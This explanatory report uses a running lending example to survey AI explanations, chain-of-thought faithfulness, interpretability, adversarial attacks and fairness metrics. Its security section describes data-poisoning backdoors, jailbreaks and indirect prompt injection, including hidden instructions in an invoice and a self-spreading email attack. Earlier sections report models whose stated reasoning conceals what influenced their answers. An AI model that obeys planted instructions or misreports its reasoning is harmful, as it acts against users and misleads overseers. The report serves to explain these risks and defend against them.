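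Explanations may fail to improve decisions because they make people follow advice more often, whether or not it is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from short profiles whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters of the participants also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people who saw none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. If so, such explanations would make it harder for a loan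 officer to catch a model's errors.

Perhaps people need practice before explanations can help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did better by 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48), and no study had varied feedback experimentally. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every choice, and their explanations still did not raise accuracy. The lender would struggle to provide such feedback, since borrowers can take years to default and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

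The results also depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations from language models were the most effective support for logical reasoning in words, possibly because readers can check the argument. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Those who received an explanation of its overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and therefore at deciding when to delegate.

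### When a language model states its reasons

A customer can ask the lender's assistant for its reasons, and many language models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both kinds of text are model outputs and may not describe what produced the answer, so the lender may still need a separate explanation method. Training mostly rewards correct answers and replies that people like, and a model can earn those rewards without explaining its answers accurately.

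Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it correctly describes the computation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides faithfulness into four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Completeness is especially demanding, because a chain of thought can contain only true statements and still omit the factor that decided the answer.

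A common way to test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer is to add a hint to the question and check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a customer who sees only the answer may not learn that a hint influenced it. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

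Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer yes both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". The two answers cannot both be right, even if the argument for each looks sensible.

Some of the reasoning steps a model writes affect its answer, but readers have trouble telling which. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reran small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and counted how often they reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first doubt, about the setup in general, had no effect, but the second, about the position of one point, raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models that tried to identify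 the important steps from the text beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it turns an input into an output, and look for patterns that correspond to concepts. They then alter those patterns and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Without this check, they could mistake a pattern that merely accompanies an answer for one that helps produce it.

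This work can show that a model's account of its own reasoning is false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

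Altering a model's activations is also a stricter test of its stated reasoning than editing the text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports such interventions on steps that models had written themselves. Each intervention had a known answer that should follow if the step mattered. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 76.9% of the steps passed. Editing the text, the usual test, gave 88.2%, which made the reasoning look more faithful than it was. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, only 54.8% passed, and the rate fell from 68% on problems with two steps to 30% on problems with six.

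Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal concepts active during a chain of thought with those behind the model's direct answer. They removed the shared concepts and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The drop varied greatly between layers of the model, and overlap in concepts did not reliably show that those concepts drove the answer.

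Interpretability tools have not yet proved useful for predicting a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations by whether they helped predict how a model would respond to changed prompts. On Qwen3-8B, interpretability tools added nothing to what a predictor could learn from the transcript, with or without a chain of thought. This is only one fairly small model, and better tools may do better. For now, if the lender suspects that customers' names affect its assistant's replies, it will learn more by changing the names and rerunning the requests than from these tools.

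### What developers disclose

The lender also relies on the assistant's developer for basic facts about the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers on 100 indicators, which cover how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, the latest as of December 2026.

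Changes in method partly explain both the rise in scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise to letting companies submit reports containing information they had not previously published. For 2025 the team revised the indicators, several of which became harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team also scored four companies for the first time.

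Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, although the new criteria may explain some of the decline.

The 2025 scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, so a lender that cares about disclosure has some choice of supplier. But companies generally said little about their training data, and none adequately disclosed how much that data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate their models. A lender comparing assistants by their test scores therefore cannot tell how much of a score comes from answers that were in the training data.

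## Security: poisoning, evasion and other deliberate attacks

Security work on AI assumes an attacker who chooses what to feed a system to make it fail. The lender might face an applicant who games the credit form, a fraud ring that corrupts its loan records, or a stranger who hides instructions in a document that the chat assistant will read. If the assistant does damage that no attacker intended, that is a safety problem.

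Many of the lender's protections are the same as for any software, such as strong passwords and regular updates. Machine learning adds weaknesses because a model learns its behaviour from data, which outsiders can often influence.

### How researchers classify attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, leave out accidental faults and conventional hacking. They classify the remaining attacks by the attacker's goal, by the stage at which the attack happens, and by what the attacker controls and knows. There are four goals:

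- **Availability:** making the system slow or useless for everyone else.
- **Integrity:** making it produce the outputs the attacker wants.
- **Privacy:** extracting information about the training data, or about the model itself.
- **Misuse:** getting round the restrictions that a developer has placed on a generative system.

The table shows how the main types of attack might look at the lender.

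| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Influence over the training data or the model | Fraudsters create loan records that teach the credit model a false pattern |
| Evasion | Use | Control over an input | An applicant adjusts the entries on a form until the score passes |
| Privacy attack | Use | The ability to query the model | An outsider uses membership inference to find out whether a neighbour has borrowed from the lender |
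| Misuse | Mostly use | The ability to send messages | A customer gets the assistant to draft a scam letter |

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, as an applicant on the lender's website can. Defenders usually test against white-box attacks as the worst case, because secrecy gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try the same attack on the real one.

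### Evasion: many small changes in one direction

Suppose the lender replaces its two-feature score with one that adds up 100 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and each with a weight of 0.1. Raising one feature by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the score. Raising all of them by 0.05 adds

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

The refused applicant from the last section scored −0.05 and needed 0.25. With these changes she would score 0.45, although no entry on her form would change by more than a twentieth of its scale. If some weights were negative, she would lower those features instead. If r is the largest change she can make to any feature, she can move the score by up to r × Σ|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. Small changes can therefore add up to a larger shift in the score when a model has more features.

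Accidental errors of the same size do much less damage, because they mostly cancel out. If every feature were off by 0.05, up or down at random, the score would typically change by about 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. Such errors would get this applicant approved less than one time in a billion.

Robustness covers both cases, but security covers only the attacker's. A test with random errors therefore says almost nothing about security.

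Neural networks have no single weight for each feature, but an attacker who knows the model can calculate which change to an input would raise the model's loss fastest. In 2013, two research groups independently used this approach to fool classifiers. The changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice. Later researchers made the attack work on physical objects, for instance with black and white stickers on road signs.

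A loan applicant trying to fool a model has less freedom to alter its input than someone editing a picture, because she can't rewrite her credit bureau record and her entries have to be consistent with one another. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty in network security, where attack methods designed for images produce inputs that could not exist.

Real attackers often use cruder methods. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than calculation. ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, including some by people wearing masks or using pictures of someone else. Invented salaries are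 probably a bigger risk to the lender than mathematically optimized application forms.

### Adversarial training and its price

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered inputs. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small even after an attacker has altered every example:

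min_θ (1/n) × Σ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r} L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the change to application xᵢ, r is the largest change allowed, yᵢ is the true outcome and L is the loss. Cresswell describes the procedure as two alternating steps.

1. For each example in a batch, search for the allowed change that raises the loss most.
2. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples, keeping their correct outcomes.

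The search in the first step adds a lot of computation to training. The model also usually becomes less accurate on unaltered inputs. In a variation on the lender's score, suppose each of the 100 features is on average 0.04 higher among borrowers who repaid than among those who defaulted. Each is a weak clue, but together they separate the two groups' average scores by 100 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.4, which could be very useful for sorting honest applicants. An attacker who can add 0.5 to a score can cross that gap. Adversarial training therefore makes the model rely less on these weak clues and more on features that differ by more than an attacker can fake. This makes the model harder to game, but it loses information that helped it sort the honest majority.

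Vassilev and colleagues regard some trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. Adversarial training can also have side effects on fairness and privacy. For a credit model, checking salaries with employers may be a better first step, since it takes that input out of the attacker's control without reducing accuracy.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning, unlike evasion, changes what the model learns. Some poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything, which the lender would probably notice from its usual accuracy checks. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen cases and is much harder to spot.

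A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input. For example, a fraud ring might repay many small loans that all share some unusual detail. A credit model retrained on those loans could learn to associate the detail with safe borrowers, and the ring could then include it in applications for large loans it doesn't intend to repay. The lender would struggle to find this backdoor by testing, because the model would treat everyone else normally. Cleaning the data might not help either, because every record would be accurate.

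Poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker has to influence training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than 24 hours, after users taught it to post abuse. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

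Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that far fewer poisoned documents can be enough. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

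The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The 250 documents produced rises of over 200. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The extra clean text that a larger model trains on therefore did not weaken the attack, although researchers had expected it to.

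The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

This is strong evidence that size alone does not protect a model, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence that someone could poison the lender's assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made an agent take harmful actions might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text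 gradually weakened the backdoor.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. The lender's rules for the assistant, a customer's question and a letter the customer uploads all arrive together, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions into text the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command.

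In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. One example is a jailbreak, which gets around a developer's restrictions, for instance to obtain help with a crime. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned good safety ratings under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it.

In the indirect form, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. Suppose a customer asks the lender's assistant to explain an invoice she received by email. The sender has included instructions for the assistant, perhaps in print too small for her to notice. If the assistant follows them, it acts for the sender without the customer knowing.

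If a chatbot can only talk, the sender could use it to give the customer false information or persuade her to reveal something. An agent can carry out the sender's instruction, such as looking up her account or moving a payment. It also gives attackers more openings, because each web page, email or search result it retrieves becomes part of its input. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an email containing injected instructions could spread like a computer worm, by making an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book.

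Security specialists treat prompt injection as a current threat. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), the non-profit OWASP ranked it first in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. Microsoft's security response team describes the indirect form as one of the most common techniques in real incidents.

### Guarantees and obstacles

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within a set limit can succeed, while others only make attacks harder. For example, with the 100-feature score, an applicant who scores −0.30 is 0.55 below the cut-off, and changes of up to 0.05 per feature can add at most 0.5. No attack within that limit, known or unknown, can get her approved.

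Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee for more complicated models. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a calculation shows how much an attacker could alter the input without changing the result.

A comparable defence against poisoning divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the majority vote. Each poisoned record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote among 100 models is 60 to 40 to refuse a loan, nine poisoned records could narrow it to 51 to 49 but not reverse the decision.

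Defences without a proof of robustness have often failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that defeated 13 published defences against evasion by designing an attack for each, and another that got past 10 methods of detecting altered inputs. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but it has no general proof either.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
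| Adversarial training | Nothing in general, though it makes evasion harder | Stronger attacks and other kinds of change |
| Randomised smoothing | The same answer for changes up to a calculated size, on some inputs | Larger changes and the remaining inputs |
| Formal verification (a mathematical proof about one particular network) | The same answer for every change within a stated limit | Large models, for which the proof takes too much computation |
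| Voting among models trained on separate data | The same answer despite a calculated number of poisoned records | Attacks with more records |
| Filtering the training data | Nothing, though it can remove obvious poison | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Training or filters against prompt injection | Nothing, though they block many known attacks | New wordings |
| Fixed limits on what an agent can do | No forbidden action, whatever the agent reads, if the limits themselves work | Harmful use of permitted actions |

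No defence in the table guarantees that a language model will ignore an injected instruction. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit what those injections can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) develops this idea in ten case studies, where designers restrict the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure.

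The lender could enforce such limits with ordinary software outside the model. It might let the assistant open only the logged-in customer's account and move a payment by at most 14 days. A hidden instruction could still change a payment date against the customer's wishes, but it couldn't empty the account or open anyone else's. The lender would also have to control where the assistant can send information, since a message to an outside address could reveal the customer's balance. The drawback of these limits is that a customer with an unusual request would have to wait for a member of staff.

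### What organisations defend against

In a 2025 survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 72% considered cybersecurity a relevant AI risk and 61% said their organisations were working to reduce it. Security and risk concerns were the most common obstacle to using agents at full scale, named by 62%. But "cybersecurity" includes stolen passwords as well as poisoned data, so these figures do not show how many organisations defend against attacks on the models.

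The *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* from DSIT, the British government department responsible for technology, covers 350 businesses that were using or considering AI in early 2024. Of these, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI (IFF Research, 2025). In the government's later, broader survey of security breaches, only 24% of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI had such practices, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The two surveys sampled different businesses, so the figures do not show that these practices became less common.

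Many machine-learning practitioners seem not to know the common attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned, including evasion and poisoning. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues found that a background in security was associated with concern about such attacks, while a background in machine learning was not. They surveyed only 12 professionals, so this is only weak evidence that security training matters more than experience with models.

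Some of the indifference may be reasonable. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worry little because organisations give outsiders little access to their models, which leaves attackers few openings. Outsiders have fairly little access to the lender's credit model if applicants see only an approval or a refusal and staff check what they submit. The chat assistant is much more exposed, because any customer can send it messages and strangers can write the documents it reads.

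*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) reports on a trial of methods for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. The system in the trial handled untrusted inputs and sensitive customer information. The practitioners who took part consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable threats the methods uncovered, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All the methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. At the lender, such a threat might be an employee who approves whatever the assistant proposes.

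## Fairness: comparing outcomes between groups

An AI system can allocate unfairly, by withholding something people want, such as a loan or a job, or represent people unfairly, by demeaning a group or giving a distorted picture of it. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's Gemini model, in February 2024, produced pictures of soldiers and politicians of varied race and gender, even for historical settings in which nearly all of them had been men of European descent. The pictures misrepresented the past, though they didn't deny anyone a loan or a job. In an older case, researchers found that a model trained on Google News associated "computer programmer" strongly with men and "homemaker" strongly with women.

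Evidence of one kind of harm does not establish the other. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, point out that audits often report which groups a model links to which occupations without showing that these links change any decision. A model that associates engineering with men might still score a woman's application correctly. Conversely, the lender's assistant could be polite to everyone while the credit model rejects applicants from one group who would have repaid.

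### Similar people and average people

Individual fairness is the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed it as a limit:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for applicant x, D measures how far apart two applicants' probabilities are, and d measures how different the applicants are for the purpose of the decision. If d is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two applicants' chances of approval can differ by at most 5 percentage points. Differential privacy is a special case of this condition, with datasets in place of people.

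The difficulty is choosing d. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts, but one has a short credit history because she moved to the country last year. Somebody has to decide whether they count as similar, and that decision largely determines what is fair. Dwork and colleagues thought a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they wanted it to be public.

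Group fairness avoids this problem by comparing whole groups. Let A be an applicant's group. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would default on a loan, and Ŷ = 1 if the model predicts a default, in which case the lender refuses. S is the model's risk score before anyone applies a cut-off. The common metrics require the following to hold for groups a and b:

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity: the lender refuses the same share of each group. Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = b].
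- Equalised odds: among people who would repay, the lender refuses the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default. Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b], for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Predictive parity: among refused applicants, the same share of each group would have defaulted. Pr[Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a] = Pr[Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b].
- Calibration: a given score means the same risk in each group. Pr[Y = 1 | S = s, A = a] = Pr[Y = 1 | S = s, A = b], for every score s.

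Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by selecting borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it refused the same share of applicants in each. If the groups default at different rates, even a perfectly accurate model would violate demographic parity. The paper also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to the people who would repay.

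The four-fifths rule in American employment law is a looser version of demographic parity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate. Fairness researchers now use the ratio well beyond employment.

### Why the metrics conflict

It would be convenient if a good model could satisfy all of these metrics, but usually none can. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this with a short piece of algebra about the errors within one group. It uses four quantities:

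- p is the share of the group that would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the lender refuses.

As a fraction of the whole group, the correctly refused defaulters are p × (1 − FNR). For every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the wrongly refused good payers are p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Good payers make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing by that gives

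FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different default rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation. Their false positive rates must therefore differ, unless the model never refuses a good payer.

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, and 20% of the first group would default but 10% of the second. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the numbers are as follows.

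| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Would repay | 800 | 900 |
| Refused | 200 | 100 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 120 | 60 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 80 | 40 |
| Share of good payers refused | 10% | 4.4% |

A refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the lender refuses the same share of would-be defaulters in each. Yet an applicant who would have repaid is more than twice as likely to be refused in the first group as in the second. The four-fifths rule would not flag this, because the lender approves 80% of one group and 90% of the other, a ratio of 0.89, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

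The lender could lower the first group's false positive rate to 4.4%, the same as the other group's, by randomly approving five in every nine of the applicants it had refused in the first group. PPV would stay at 0.6, but the lender would then catch only 27% of the defaulters in that group, compared with 60% in the other.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. If the lender refuses defaulters at the same rate in both groups, and good payers at the same lower rate, it must refuse a larger share of the group with the higher default rate. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. If equal shares of both groups received each score, and each score meant the same risk, the two groups would have the same default rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues with showing that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration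 are incompatible when default rates differ.

Some researchers think people overstate the importance of these proofs, which concern exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that many models can satisfy equal error rates and predictive parity at once if one allows a small margin and the groups' underlying rates differ only moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets with similar results. If the lender in the example allowed PPV to be 0.65 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, it would refuse 8.1% of good payers in the first group and 5.5% in the second. This is an improvement, but someone would still have to decide whether the remaining gaps were small enough.

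The proof also rests on assumptions that do not always hold. It assumes that default rates are fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to a lender's rules, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold. It also assumes yes-or-no outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example of a model that predicts a quantity, as a lender might predict the size of a loss, and meets comparable conditions even though the groups' averages differ.

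### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were arrested again within two years. Among those who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

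Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own tables support this fairly well. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Because these rates differed, a score with predictive parity could not also have equal error rates. By Chouldechova's identity, if COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for black defendants as it had for white defendants, the false positive rates would still have been about 38% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

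The rearrest rates are open to question. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had raised the overall rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it barely affected the false positive and false negative rates. A more basic problem is that the rates measure arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will be too high, and a score that is well calibrated to arrests can exaggerate that group's risk of offending.

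More statistics could not settle which metric COMPAS should have met. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which PPV measures, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate. ProPublica made this point in its reply to the company. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and observes that the harm depends on what the score is used for. A false positive is more harmful when it lengthens a sentence than when it leads to extra support.

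The law also affects the choice, since employers have to consider the four-fifths rule. For the lender, equal opportunity seems the best moral fit, because the people the lender most clearly wrongs are those it refuses who would have repaid. But the lender cannot measure equal opportunity directly, since refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Measuring demographic parity requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups, which helps explain why it remains popular despite its flaws.

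### Changing the data, the training or the cut-off

Once an organisation has chosen a metric, it can intervene at three points. Cresswell describes each intervention as deliberately treating groups differently to make their outcomes more alike.

The earliest stage at which the lender can intervene is the data. If it has few past loans to one group, it can collect more data on that group or give the existing loans more weight. But altering the data can also distort measurements of fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that both groups had equal success rates. The usual metrics then showed parity, but a comparison with data from field experiments on employers still showed a disparity of about 10%.

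The next point is training. Engineers can add a term to the loss for the gap in errors between groups:

average loss + k × |FPR_a − FPR_b|

A larger k narrows the gap but lowers accuracy more. In practice, training uses smoother approximations of the error rates, because it adjusts the model in small steps and a count of refusals changes in jumps.

The last point is the decision. Hardt and colleagues showed how to set a separate cut-off for each group without changing the trained model. To achieve equal opportunity, the lender would ease the cut-off for the first group until it refused only 4.4% of good payers there too. Equalised odds may also require the lender to decide some applications near the cut-off by lottery. Hardt and colleagues argue that their approach puts the burden of poor prediction on the lender rather than on the group it predicts badly, and so gives the lender a reason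 to gather better data.

Separate cut-offs for each group take little work to apply and are easy to check, but they make the different treatment explicit. Two applicants with the same score could get different decisions because of their race, which many people consider unfair and the law may forbid.

Deleting race and sex from the data is a more intuitive remedy, but it usually fails because other features carry the same information. If 90% of one group live in a certain district and only 10% of the other do, a model that marks down the district will penalise the first group at nine times the rate of the second, even with no data on race. Anthis and colleagues give the example of the Apple Card, whose critics included married couples in which the wife had received a much lower credit limit than her husband. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, answered that it did not base decisions on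 gender. That may well have been true, but the decisions could still have relied on features associated with gender. Deleting race and sex also makes gaps between groups harder to find, because every group metric requires knowing who belongs to which group.

### Why language models fit the metrics badly

The lender can apply these metrics to its credit model because every applicant gets a yes or no and the approved ones later repay or default. When a customer asks the chat assistant to explain a bill, the answer isn't a yes or no that can be counted, and no later event proves it right. The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise objects that group metrics require labelled outcomes and a count of people from each group, and that generated text provides neither.

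Anthis and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than measurement, because a general-purpose model has no fixed population over which to compare groups and its uses have different requirements. A model used for lending should ignore an applicant's sex, but one that assists a doctor often needs the patient's. Removing such information from the training text would not work, since language models can infer a writer's age, sex and location from ordinary posts. Developers also cannot assume that a system is fair because each part is, since two models that are fair separately can be unfair when one uses the other's output.

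Developers intervene in language models at the same stages. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes balancing the training text between groups, adding fairness terms to the loss, and rewarding the model for replies that human or automated raters judge to be fair. Deciding what counts as a fair reply is harder than making these changes.

Most tests have been based on the assumption that a fair model ignores group differences. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were of this kind. They wrote 16,000 questions, and the answers to half of them depend on recognising a difference between groups. In one, the model has to pick which item a shop with a no-hats rule might forbid an interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the baseball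 cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

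These models date from 2024, and later ones may do better. The finding that a model can score well on a bias test by ignoring relevant facts is more likely to remain true.

### Auditing language models that screen job applicants

Fairness metrics become useful again when an organisation uses a language model for one repeated decision. Hiring is the most studied case, and the legal stakes are rising. Nearly all the largest American companies use Workday's screening software. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against black, female and older applicants.

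Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to inviting that candidate to a telephone interview.

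The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of its 24,024 pairs, 953 led to an interview for the white candidate only and 443 for the black candidate only. A field experiment on large American employers had found a 1.6-point gap in the same direction. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though the two smallest of these gaps could be due to chance given the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

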